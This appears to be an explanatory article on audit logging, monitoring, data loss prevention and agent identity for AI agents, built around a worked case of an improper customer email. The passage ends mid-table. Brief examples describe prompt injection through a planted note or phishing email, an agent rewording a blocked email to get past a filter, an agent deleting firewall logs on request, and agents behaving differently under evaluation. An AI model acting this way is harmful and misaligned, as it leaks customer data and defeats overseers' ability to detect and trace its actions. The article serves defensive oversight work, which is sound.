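# Logging, monitoring and data loss prevention for AI agents before go-live, and telling agent actions from human ones

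## AI agents in company systems and the records they leave

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. It works with tools, outside data sources, a memory and planning software, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which agencies from five countries wrote in May 2026. Companies use agents to automate routine tasks, do research, write software and watch for security problems. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey covered in ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*, 85% of organisations already ran agents in production.

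An agent that can read records and send messages can send the wrong information to the wrong person, and the company then has to work out how it happened. Permission settings help only a little, because they list what the agent could have done. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) distinguishes knowing what an agent may do from proving what it did. That proof has to come from records that some system made as the agent acted.

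### How an agent acts

Suppose an employee asks an agent to write to a customer about a late delivery. The agent's software sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that a tool is often a wrapper around an existing interface to the company's systems, with a description of what it does and which inputs it takes. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a customer database search and an account number. This is a tool call, a single request by an agent to another system.

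The model cannot open the database itself. The surrounding software passes the model's call to the database, which checks it and returns the record. The software adds the record to the model's input, and the model runs again and either makes another call or writes its answer. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and note that it can repeat several times for one request.

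Nobody has to fix the order of tool calls in advance. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

Before the database returns a record, it must identify the principal making the request and check whether that principal may see the record. A principal is a person, agent or service that a system can identify and give permissions to. A credential is what a principal presents to prove its identity or permissions, such as a password, key or token. NIST defines a credential more strictly, as something that ties an identity to an authenticator (such as a password or key) that its holder possesses and controls. Many of the credentials that agents carry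 do not meet this definition. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that static keys and bearer tokens work for anyone who gets hold of them, so they do not prove identity. If the agent holds the employee's token, the database will record the employee as the principal whether the employee or the agent ran the search. This is called impersonation. Under delegation, the agent acts for the employee but stays identifiable as the agent.

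An agent often presents its credential to a server that hosts the tool, which then presents another credential to the database behind it. South found in 2025 that the protocol had not fully standardised this second step and that companies often built their own version. One tool call can therefore leave two log entries under different principals.

Many companies put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway can record, check or block each tool call. In the design South describes, the gateway intercepts the call and a separate service uses the company's rules to decide whether to permit it.

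An audit log records who did what to which resource, when and with what result, so that the record can serve as evidence. NIST's glossary entry *audit log* includes the phrase "documentary evidence of specific events". A trace links the steps of one run of software by cause and effect. Audit logs may not show these links, since a database entry and a mail entry made a second apart can sit in two logs with nothing to connect them. An audit trail must be complete enough for someone to reconstruct a sequence of events from beginning to result, according to NIST's glossary entry *audit trail*.

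The loop also has a weakness that matters for any investigation, because the model receives requests, customer records, incoming emails and web pages all as text and may treat any of it as an instruction. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. The government guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-reading agent to download malware, and warns that web search results can also carry instructions.

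### One email and the complaint that follows

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works through a case that could happen in almost any office. An agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. A policy check had blocked an earlier attempt. The table sets out the whole run, assuming that the agent works under the employee's account and that a gateway controls the mail tool.

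| What happens | Which systems could hold a record of it |
|---|---|
| The employee asks for the email | The agent's own trace |
| The agent reads customer records | The database's audit log, the trace |
| The agent drafts an email | The trace only |
| A policy check blocks the first attempt to send | The gateway's log, the trace |
| The agent changes the text and tries again | The gateway's log, the trace |
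| A person approves the new version | The approval tool or the gateway |
| The email goes out | The mail server's log, the gateway's log, the trace |
| The recipient complains the next day | Someone's inbox |

A company that kept only the database and mail server logs would see that the employee's account read some customer records and sent an email, both of which look routine. The blocked attempt never reached the mail server, so the server has no entry for it.

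An investigator will want to know what happened, whether the rules allowed it, who was responsible, what data left the company and whether anything could have stopped it. Nian and colleagues ask the first three questions and derive five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an audit has to reach.

The blocked attempt bears on the first two questions. Nian and colleagues argue that without a record of it, nobody can tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. Suppose also that the rule required a person's approval for such an email. If the log has no place for approvals, the investigator cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events the log contains.

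Responsibility is spread out even in this small case. The employee asked for the email, the model wrote it, somebody approved it, and somebody had earlier given the agent access to the records. An outsider may also be responsible. If the customer's file contained a note instructing any reader to include the full account history in replies, the disclosure began with whoever wrote the note, and retraining the employee would not prevent it from happening again.

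To establish what data left, the investigator has to compare what the agent read with what it sent. A log entry that records a database call but not the query or the returned data is close to useless for this. In Nian and colleagues' version, the agent also queries an outside service before it writes the email. Data could also leave through that query, and the email's recipient would not know about it.

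Whether anything could have stopped the email depends partly on the approval. A record of approval proves only that someone clicked a button. NIST warns that people start clicking "allow" by reflex when agents ask too often, so it would help to know what was on the approver's screen and how many other requests came in that hour.

### Four functions that are easy to confuse

Logs provide evidence for investigating an incident afterwards, provided they survive, but they do not prevent it. The government guidance gives an example in which an agent that installs software updates has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

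Monitoring means examining an agent's activity as it happens or soon afterward to catch problems. In the example, a rule might flag an agent that changes a blocked email and immediately tries to send it again, or one that opens far more customer records than a single email needs. The usual tool is a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and searches them for threats. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that a SIEM compares activity with a baseline of normal business and raises alerts when it finds deviations. Rules that are too loose miss real incidents, and overly strict ones produce so many false alarms that staff stop responding promptly to real ones.

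Companies seem to notice out-of-scope access late. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Delinea, in which 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on which data AI tools may reach. Fewer than one in five organisations had caught the latest out-of-scope access as it happened. Respondents often said that detection took a day or longer, and in the example, a day's delay means that the customer notices first. Delinea has a commercial interest in the problem, and the respondents were reporting on themselves, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, far more organisations had a policy than caught the latest breach as it happened.

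Data loss prevention (DLP) covers controls that detect or block sensitive data moving to places it should not go. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, crediting NIST, includes both unauthorised use and unauthorised transmission of such data. The policy check that stopped the first email may well have been a DLP control that found, for example, an account number in the draft. The second version got past it, perhaps because the agent rewrote the passage so that the filter no longer recognised it, or because the filter never looked for the kind of information that the customer complained about. DLP can also act earlier in the run. South describes a control that masks personal details before a database record reaches the model, so the model cannot repeat them in an email. The government guidance calls for DLP controls tuned specifically to how agents behave.

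Automated response is an action that a system takes against an agent without waiting for a person, such as revoking its access. Security teams often run it from a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which applies prepared "playbooks" when particular events occur. After the first DLP block, which stopped only one message, a playbook could have prevented the second attempt by withdrawing the agent's permission to send mail until somebody had reviewed the case. However, the 2025 guidance warns that a badly configured playbook can mistake normal work for an incident and interrupt services, and it generally ranks a well-run SIEM as the higher priority.

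One gateway may perform all four functions within a few milliseconds, which is probably why people treat them as one, but each can fail separately. If a gateway blocks the email but keeps no record, it protects the customer that time and leaves the company unable to explain what its agent was trying to do. Nian and colleagues argue against the view that blocking matters more than auditing, because a blocked action needs an explanation, a permitted one needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of where it came from.

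Testing the model before release is separate from all four. Testers give the model prepared tasks and attacks and estimate how often it misbehaves. Good testing makes a harmful email less likely, but it cannot establish what an agent did for a particular employee on a particular afternoon. It also covers only part of what can go wrong, because the tools, outside services and human approvals around a model change after the tests. The government guidance adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A company can and should test its controls before go-live, the moment an agent first acts on real data or real systems outside a test. For example, it could have the agent try to send a forbidden email to a dummy address, then check that the block, the log entry and the alert all appear. This tests the company's defences and gives little information about how the model behaves in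 general.

### Why ordinary logs fit agents poorly

Company logs developed around people and fixed programs. A person's click on "send" is a fairly clear sign that they meant to send something. South contrasts this with an agent that receives a forwarded email thread and a loose instruction, and must work out what its user wants. The log entry for the agent's action may look the same as the entry for a click, even though there is much less human intention behind the action.

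An agent can respond to the same prompt with different actions on different occasions, so details missing from its log may be permanently lost. With a fixed program, an investigator can fill gaps in the log by reading the code to work out what the program must have done.

South notes that systems often log an agent's call "indistinguishably" from the user's own. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the vendor Aembit, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. This is plausible given that 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under human identities. Logs can also miss an AI tool's influence on a human action. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* describes an employee who carries out an AI tool's recommendation. The audit log correctly names the employee but contains no sign of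 the tool.

Recording everything can make the few important lines hard to find, because agent logs are very large, repetitive and loosely structured, according to the government guidance. The logs may also be incomplete, because an agent can start sub-agents that its operators do not see, and its tools may run outside the system that the company monitors. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents share a task, an intermediate agent may drop or summarise what the person originally authorised before the last agent acts. Standards bodies have not settled how to record all this. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking industry how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation.

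## What an agent's log must record

People use the word "log" for records with different purposes. An application log holds messages that programmers write to help them find faults, such as "mail tool returned an error, trying again". The programmer chooses the wording, may change it at any time and often deletes old messages to save space. A trace is a more orderly record made up of spans. Each span records one step with its start, its end and the step that led to it, so an engineer can see, for example, that the agent tried to send an email again after a block. An audit log has to support a judgement about conduct, perhaps months later and against someone who disputes it, so it needs consistent fields, protection against undetected changes and an entry for every action that matters.

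Many traces lack some of those entries. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of runs. A sample is enough to find out why an agent is slow, but it may omit the run that a customer complains about. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source project's common format for traces, lists the fields that software should fill in when a span begins so that a sampler can use them to decide what to keep.

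Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what information it relied on. If an email contains an account number, an investigator has to infer whether the agent took it from the customer database or from an outside service. A company can still build an audit log from its traces, provided it records every action that matters rather than a sample, adds the missing fields and protects the log.

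### What agents add to an ordinary record

Control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2020 catalogue of safeguards, calls for each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people, processes or objects involved. The mail server in the example can record all six items correctly without showing that an agent was involved. Its entry might give a sent message, the time, the server's name, the network address behind the request, success, and the employee's account with the recipient's address.

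NIST also lists optional additions, including the access rule that the system applied and the individual behind a shared account. Under a related control, AU-2, a company must explain why the events it logs are enough for a later investigation. An agent's log usually needs a longer list of fields to meet that requirement.

The log should record the arguments and the result of each tool call. When an agent uses a tool to send an email, the mail server may keep only the recipient and the subject line, but the arguments contain the full text that the agent tried to send. The log needs the result because the data may change after the agent reads it. If an agent reads a customer's record on Tuesday and someone corrects it on Thursday, a new query will not show what the agent read.

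The log should give every attempt at a task the same task number and its own attempt number, so that an investigator can connect a blocked email with a later one that was sent. It should also record refusals. If a policy check refuses a call, the gateway can record which rule matched. Refusals by the model itself are harder to capture because the model makes no tool call, which leaves the gateway and the mail server with nothing to log. Only the agent's own software can record these refusals, and without that record an investigator might not know that an employee reworded a request three times until the agent complied.

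An approval entry should record the approver, the decision, the time and the exact text the approver saw. Otherwise the agent could change an email after it was approved, and the log would not show the change.

Logs can easily miss handoffs between agents. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records Agent B's call, but not that Agent A started the task or that Agent B chose the add-on during the run. Each entry needs an identifier that links it to the task's origin.

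The log should also record the versions of the model, the agent's software, its standing instructions, its tool descriptions and the company's policy rules. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a specific version, such as "gpt-4-0613". If somebody relaxed the email filter on Monday and tightened it again on Wednesday, an investigator would need the rule version in Tuesday's entry to see why the second attempt got through.

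Finally, the log should identify the sources the agent read, in enough detail to find them again. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a field for the data source, such as a document collection or a database. Recording the individual documents and the text of the search query is optional. An entry that names only the customer database is little help to an investigator who suspects a planted note in one customer's file. The log should also record changes to the agent's memory. In a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, Nian and colleagues found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit a memory file that influences its later behaviour. A line planted in that file could cause the agent to send a bad email weeks later, even if every other source it read during that run was harmless.

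These entries come from several machines, whose clocks must be synchronized. NIST recommends recording timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time or with a stated offset from it, and notes that coarse timestamps can make the order of events uncertain. An agent may make several calls within a second, so its log needs timestamps more precise than whole seconds.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a company's records are good enough, which a list of fields alone does not show. Each dimension of their measure corresponds to one part of a defensible verdict: the action, its context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible and what protects the evidence. Each dimension has two metrics.

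The table shows the metrics for the company that kept only its database and mail server logs. It assumes that four actions matter to a policy (the database read, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final send) and that the run had six phases of one step each (reading, drafting, the block, revising, approval and sending). It also assumes that the logs identify the tool and the employee's account but not the agent.

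| Dimension | Metrics | Result for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all | 2 of 4, or 0.5 |
| | Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields present, counting only actions that appear | 0.7 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases that the record reveals | 2 of 6, or 0.33 |
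| | Gap burden: total steps, or total time, in the missing phases | 4 steps |
| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle | 1 of 3, or 0.33 |
| | Audit detection latency: time from a breach until the record can establish it | Undefined, as the record establishes no breach |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started the task | 0 of 4 |
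| | Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered | 0.5 |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | 0 |
| | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record | Nothing to check |

If each action needs five fields, the database entry scores 0.6 because it lacks the query and the returned data, and the mail entry scores 0.8 because it lacks the body of the email. The fidelity score is their average, 0.7. The two missing actions do not lower this score, so Nian and colleagues pair it with a coverage rate. A log that contains every action can still score close to zero on fidelity if each entry shows only that the agent called some tool.

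Phase coverage and gap burden also measure different kinds of loss, since a record that shows nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand. The attribution metric counts unbroken links back from whatever carried out the action. For the email, the full chain runs from the mail tool to the agent to the employee. The log includes the mail tool and the employee but not the agent, so the chain breaks and only one link counts. Two of the four actions appear in the log and contribute one link each, so the average over all four is 0.5.

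The decidability score assumes three rules. The first allows only the support team's accounts to access customer records, and the database log is enough to check whether it was followed. The second requires a person to approve emails that contain customer data. The third forbids sending customer data to outside services until somebody has removed the sensitive parts. The second and third rules cannot be checked because the logs contain neither approvals nor calls to outside services.

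A run counts as auditable only if it meets the thresholds a company sets for all seven of the ten metrics that affect the result, so perfect signatures cannot make up for missing approvals. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, measure how much work an audit would take. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, and they have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

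The coverage metrics are also hard to apply in normal operation, because calculating the share of actions in the log requires a full list of the actions that took place, including those that left no entry, and nobody has one. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for phases, where a missing approval phase could mean that nobody approved or that nobody recorded it. They suggest that systems write explicit markers when a phase starts and ends. In testing, a company can script a run whose every action it knows in advance and count how many appear in the log.

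### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues focus on structural policies, which are rules a machine can check, such as requiring prior approval for a certain tool. Checking a record against such a rule can give "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Their main formal result concerns the "undecidable" cases.

Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule π, and consider all the steps in the run whose records could help decide it. Together, those records must include every field in F. If any field in F is missing from all of them, π is undecidable.

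Suppose a person must approve any email containing customer data before an agent sends it. To check whether this rule was followed, an investigator needs a record of the tool used, the time, the category of data and the approval. If a software update removes the approval field from the gateway's records, the gateway still logs the database read, the blocked attempt to send the email, a second attempt that waited ninety seconds, and the email that then went out. The investigator can't tell from these records whether a person approved the email.

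Two different sequences of events could explain those ninety seconds. A colleague called Lee may have read the new version and approved it, or nobody may have looked at it and a badly configured gateway released the message anyway when the waiting period expired. The email complies with the rule in the first case and violates it in the second, but the log entries are identical. Analysis can't determine which happened, and more entries with the same fields wouldn't help, because none of those fields records an approval.

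Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful for design. A company that starts with its rules and works out which fields each one needs can find missing fields before go-live. Otherwise, it may gather enormous amounts of data from whatever its software happens to log and find out only after an incident that its most important rule is undecidable.

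The approval field must also distinguish "no approval" from "unknown". If the gateway leaves the field blank, an investigator may not know whether nobody approved the action or the approval screen failed to report back. An explicit entry such as "wait expired, no approval" avoids this.

Another system's records can sometimes supply a field missing from the agent's log. If the approval tool keeps its own log, and both logs carry the same task number, an investigator can match the entries to find the approval. If nobody recorded the approval, later analysis cannot recreate it.

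The result does not show whether the email disclosed something it should not have, which is the customer's complaint. Whether a passage discloses too much depends on its meaning and context. Nian and colleagues leave rules that depend on meaning and context as an open problem, so a person will often have to read the email.

### Making changes to the log visible

These records are reliable only if nobody has altered the log. An employee who approved the wrong email or an administrator who misconfigured the gateway has a reason to alter it, and an agent with broad rights may do so if asked. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such changes on a four-level scale of integrity strength. At level 0, anyone with write access can change an entry without leaving a trace.

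Level 1 is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. NIST mentions hardware that enforces this physically, such as write-once recordable discs. Software can imitate this behaviour, but the protection then depends on whoever administers the software.

Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a code. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's own text together with the previous entry's hash:

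- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)

Suppose the gateway wrote three entries about the email, and somebody later replaced Lee's name with Ortiz's in the approval. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry as it now reads | Hash stored at the time | Hash recalculated now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:01 Send blocked, account number in draft | 7c1e | 7c1e |
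| 2. 14:03 Second version approved by Ortiz (originally Lee) | a94b | e350 |
| 3. 14:04 Email sent | 20d8 | 5f17 |

An auditor recalculates the hashes, starting from the first entry. Entry 1 matches but entry 2 does not, which reveals the change. If the forger had also replaced the stored a94b with e350, entry 2 would match but entry 3 would not, because the gateway calculated 20d8 from a94b. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

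Hash functions are public, so a forger with write access to the whole log file can easily change an entry and recompute every hash after it. The forger could also delete the last few entries, and the shorter chain would still be consistent. A hash chain therefore helps only if a recent hash is stored where the forger can't reach it. If an auditor has a copy of the final hash from before the tampering, the forged chain's final hash won't match it.

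Level 3 uses digital signatures. The gateway signs each entry or batch with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NIST describes the same arrangement, in which a company distributes the public key freely and keeps the secret key to itself. A forger can recalculate hashes but cannot sign them without the secret key. An outside auditor can then verify the record without trusting the company's systems.

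Signing log entries works only while the forger doesn't have the secret key. If the key sits on the same server as the log, an administrator of that server can alter an entry and sign the new version. NIST recommends storing audit records on a physically separate system, so that an attacker who takes over the audited system does not also get its records. It also recommends limiting who may manage logging, and describes a two-person rule for moving or deleting records.

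Signing records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues' test gateway, Aegis, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call for signing and policy checks together. Yet only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

A signature proves that an entry has not changed since the gateway signed it, but the entry may have been false when it was signed. If a planted instruction makes the agent's software report "approved by Lee", the gateway will sign that statement. If the agent uses Lee's credential, the log can also wrongly attribute the agent's actions to Lee, even if the software reports accurately. NIST's AU-10 control calls for irrefutable evidence that an individual "(or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. A signature made with Lee's key could satisfy this without showing whether Lee or the agent used the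 key.

Late signatures have a similar limit. If a company signs last month's log today, after a complaint, the signature can help detect changes made from now on, but not any made before the signing.

Missing entries are worse, because they leave nothing to check. Wang (2026) writes for a company that sells gateways, but warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway cannot capture planning, local tools or any call that bypasses it. If the agent sends an email by a route that avoids the gateway, the gateway's chain will show no flaw even though the email is missing from it. The best remedy is to compare records from systems that fail independently. If the mail server recorded 41 messages from the agent in one day and the gateway recorded 40, one message bypassed the gateway.

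Logging can also stop, for example when storage fills up. NIST suggests an alert and then lists possible responses, from overwriting the oldest records to shutting down the system. Overwriting seems a poor choice for an agent that can email customers, because a busy or malfunctioning agent could generate enough new records to erase the earlier ones.

### What a scan of open-source agents found

Nian and colleagues wanted to know how often real agent software meets the basic conditions for an audit. They report a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner, Agent Audit, searches code, without running it, for patterns that often lead to security problems. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

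These security findings do not directly measure whether a log is complete, so their link to auditing is inferred. If a tool runs whatever text the model passes to it, an attacker may be able to make it run commands that no log entry describes. If agents do not authenticate each other, a log cannot reliably show which of them made a request. Nian and colleagues conclude that projects with such gaps probably lack the more demanding conditions for an audit.

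That is plausible but weak evidence. Secure software may keep no records, and a company could run one of these projects behind a gateway that logs every call properly. Several of the six projects are for research, and none of the evidence comes from commercial deployments, where companies may have added their own logging.

The raw count also needs caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a newer version of the tool, it produced 680 findings. Automatic sorting marked 615 of these as likely false positives, most of which concerned powers that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. Of the rest, 31 were confirmed and 34 still needed a person to check them. Nobody has shown how many of the original 617 would remain after the same checks. Nian and colleagues also built the scanner, and they acknowledge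 that independent replication would strengthen the case.

### Common formats: OpenTelemetry and OCSF

If every agent product names its log fields differently, a company has to translate the names before it can search the logs together. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, the main attempt to fix this for traces, have changed quickly. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository to let them develop at their own pace, and Wang reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release there on August 21. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mentions no stable release in its monthly summaries through October.

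The conventions cover much of what an investigation needs. The agent fields from shortly before the move include the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the data source and the model. Related conventions for the Model Context Protocol let a call carry a trace identifier, so that investigators can link the tool server's records to the agent's. However, no agent field records approvals, policy decisions or the human user. A company that recorded only these agent fields could not check whether the approval rule in the email example was followed.

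Prompts, answers and standing instructions are not recorded by default, and OpenTelemetry warns that they may contain sensitive information. This default is sensible for debugging, but a company that has not considered it may find out after an incident that it has a record of the agent's steps without any of the text.

Frequent changes to the format also cause problems. Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive versions, including one that replaced the field for the system behind a model with a field for its provider. A monitoring rule that searches for the old name will find nothing in the new records, and people may not notice. OpenTelemetry also says existing tools should not switch versions by default, so two agents in the same company may use different names for the same thing. Each record should therefore include its format version.

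Security teams have a different common format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which describes events uniformly so that a SIEM can search logs from many products. According to AWS, version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, with details of the model, the amount of text it processed and the role of each message. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party edition of the schema, already draws on a development version of 1.9. In that edition, the AI profile attaches to existing event types, such as calls to other software, database activity and program launches. When an agent reads a database, the record can therefore remain an ordinary database event with extra AI fields, and a company's existing searches will still find it.

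OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, gives an example log entry for one agent passing a task to another. The entry lists the acting agent in the user field, with "AI Agent" as its type, and includes a correlation number that connects the event to others. This is much better than logging the event under an employee's name. But the sender and the receiver are both agents, so an investigator must follow the correlation number to find the person who wanted the task done.

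A company will probably need both OpenTelemetry to record the steps of a run and OCSF to record the events its security team searches. It will also need its own fields for approvals and policy decisions until the industry settles on common ones.

### Should a company log everything?

There is a good argument for recording every prompt, every document and all the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Nobody knows in advance which details investigators will need, and in the email case, a note planted in the customer's file would show up only in a record of the text the agent read.

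Agent logs can be surprisingly large, mainly because the software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step. If a task takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 words, the task produces 20,000 words of distinct text, but a log that stores the full input at every step will hold 210,000. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of this repetition, but the log can still be hard to search. Greptime reports that an earlier OpenTelemetry design, with a separate event for each message, flooded long conversations with events that were painful to query. NIST also warns that unnecessary fields can mislead investigators and make relevant information harder to find.

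Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete log of the email run contains the customer's record, both drafts and the information that should never have left the company. Engineers without access to the customer database may be able to read all of this in the log. NIST advises companies to limit personal information in audit records to what a privacy assessment has identified. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a tension with data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need.

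Logs can also collect secrets. An employee may paste a password into a request, or an agent may pass an access token as an argument to a tool. Anyone who reads the log can then use the password or token, and other logs will record their actions under the employee's or agent's name, which makes those logs unreliable as evidence. The simplest protection is to add credentials to a call only after the gateway has logged it, and to record which credential the agent used without recording its value.

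A model's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than the documents the agent read and the calls it made. The model generates this reasoning like any other text, and it may not describe what led to the tool call. If the planted note caused the disclosure, the reasoning might still read "the customer will want the full account history" and never mention the note. An investigator who took this at face value would conclude that the agent had shown poor judgement. Stated reasoning can suggest where to look, so it may be worth keeping for a short time, but it should be labelled in the log as the model's output. OpenTelemetry's format does not solve this problem because, as Wang notes, its spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

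Nian and colleagues answer the objections about cost and privacy by arguing for better-designed evidence. One option is redaction, where software masks sensitive values before it writes an entry. But if it replaces every account number with the same row of asterisks, the investigator can no longer tell whose number was in the email. It could instead replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same number would then have the same code in the database entry and in the email, so an investigator could match them without seeing the number. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because someone could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

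A company can also store texts separately from the facts about them. The main log holds times, tools, versions, decisions and a hash of each text, and the security team can search it freely. The texts go in another store, which fewer people can read and which keeps data for less time. OpenTelemetry supports a similar division, with an optional event that holds inputs and outputs independently of the main trace. The arrangement works well with a hash chain, because if the chain contains only the hash of an email, the company can delete the email when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. Until then, the hash shows whether the stored text is the original. Hashes of short or predictable texts also need a secret key, for the same reason that hashes of account numbers do.

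The most minimal option is to log only metadata and no text. If the log shows that the agent opened customer 4471's record and then emailed customer 4417, the agent probably confused the two numbers. The log can also show whether the approval rule was followed, provided it has an approval field. It cannot show what the email disclosed or whether the customer's file contained a planted note, and document numbers alone do not show what the agent read if somebody has edited the documents since.

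Nian and colleagues have not established which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit, so each company has to check them against its own rules. A reasonable starting point is to keep metadata for every action, and restricted copies of the full text for actions that are hard to undo, such as emails, payments and deletions, along with what the agent read before taking them. The company can then ask someone to work out from a redacted test log what the agent disclosed and why.

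## Who acted: the person, the agent or both

A mail server's log usually has one field for the user, and in the email example that field holds the employee's name. This was enough when the same person decided to write an email, wrote it and sent it. With an agent, several people and programs may share those steps, and a single name doesn't show which steps that person took.

### The roles behind the "user" field

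In this example, the employee, Novak, asked for the email, and a colleague, Lee, authorised the final version. An agent planned the work by choosing which records to read and what to write. It then handed the sending to a second agent, which executed the action by calling the mail tool. The head of customer support answers for both agents, deciding what they may do and dealing with the consequences when they go wrong. An investigator who sees only "user: Novak" can't tell which of these roles Novak had.

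Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a design for enforcing rules while agents run. Every entry in the agent's trace must carry an "attribution tuple", a fixed set of six items:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

| Item | Meaning | Value for the email |
|---|---|---|
| P | The chain of principals, starting with whoever began the task | Novak, planning agent, sending agent |
| planner | The agent that selected the action | Planning agent |
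| executor | The agent that made the tool call | Sending agent |
| tool | The tool it called | Mail tool |
| auth | The permissions that everyone in the chain shares | Send email |
| C_eval | The rules that the system checked, with the results | Approval required: given by Lee |

The fifth item needs a short calculation. Suppose Novak may read customer records, send emails and issue refunds. The planning agent may read customer records and send emails, and the sending agent may send emails and text messages. Sending emails is the only permission all three share, so it is all the chain may do. Adding another agent can remove permissions from this shared list but can't add any. The mail tool has to check the shared list, because if it checks only the sending agent's credential, Novak could send a text message through the agent without being allowed to send one.

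Some actions need authority from several people, such as a purchase that a manager and the finance department must both approve. Besanson's design requires authority from all of them by default, and a company has to declare any exception where one person's authority is enough.

Besanson tested the design on 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, and a checking program found a chain of principals for every action. This shows that software can keep such records, but a complete chain can still be wrong. If the planning agent sent an email that Novak never asked for, the agent's software could still list Novak at the start of the chain.

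The tuple also has no item for who is responsible for the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* covers this role with a separate layer for the operator, the organisation that sets up the agent and takes responsibility for running it. It also recommends a register that gives each agent an identifier and an owner. If the register keeps past owners and the dates of their ownership, a log entry needs only the agent's identifier and the time for an investigator to look up who was responsible.

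The same review defines an "attribution gap" as a class of calls that pass authentication but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It describes these calls as more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate. The mail server can confirm that a credential is valid and belongs to Novak's account, but the company can't show that Novak wanted the email. Identifying the agent isn't enough either, because a log can correctly show which agent sent the email without recording the task it was working on.

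### Four arrangements for identifying an agent

OAuth is a common standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without the person's password. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* extends it to cover both delegation, where the agent stays identifiable, and impersonation, where the system receiving the token can identify only the person. In a draft of that extension, Jones adds that other parts of the company's identity system may have information about an impersonation, but they don't have to. For example, the login service might have a record of giving Novak's token to an agent even though the mail server can identify only Novak.

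Companies identify agents in four main ways. The table shows an invented log entry for the same email under each, assuming that one agent does all the work.

| Arrangement | Entry in the mail server's log | Does it show that an agent acted? | Which agent? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's session | `14:04 sent to customer-4471 by novak` | No | No | It names Novak, but Novak may have sent it personally |
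| A shared service account | `14:04 sent to customer-4471 by svc-support` | Only if people never use the account | No | No |
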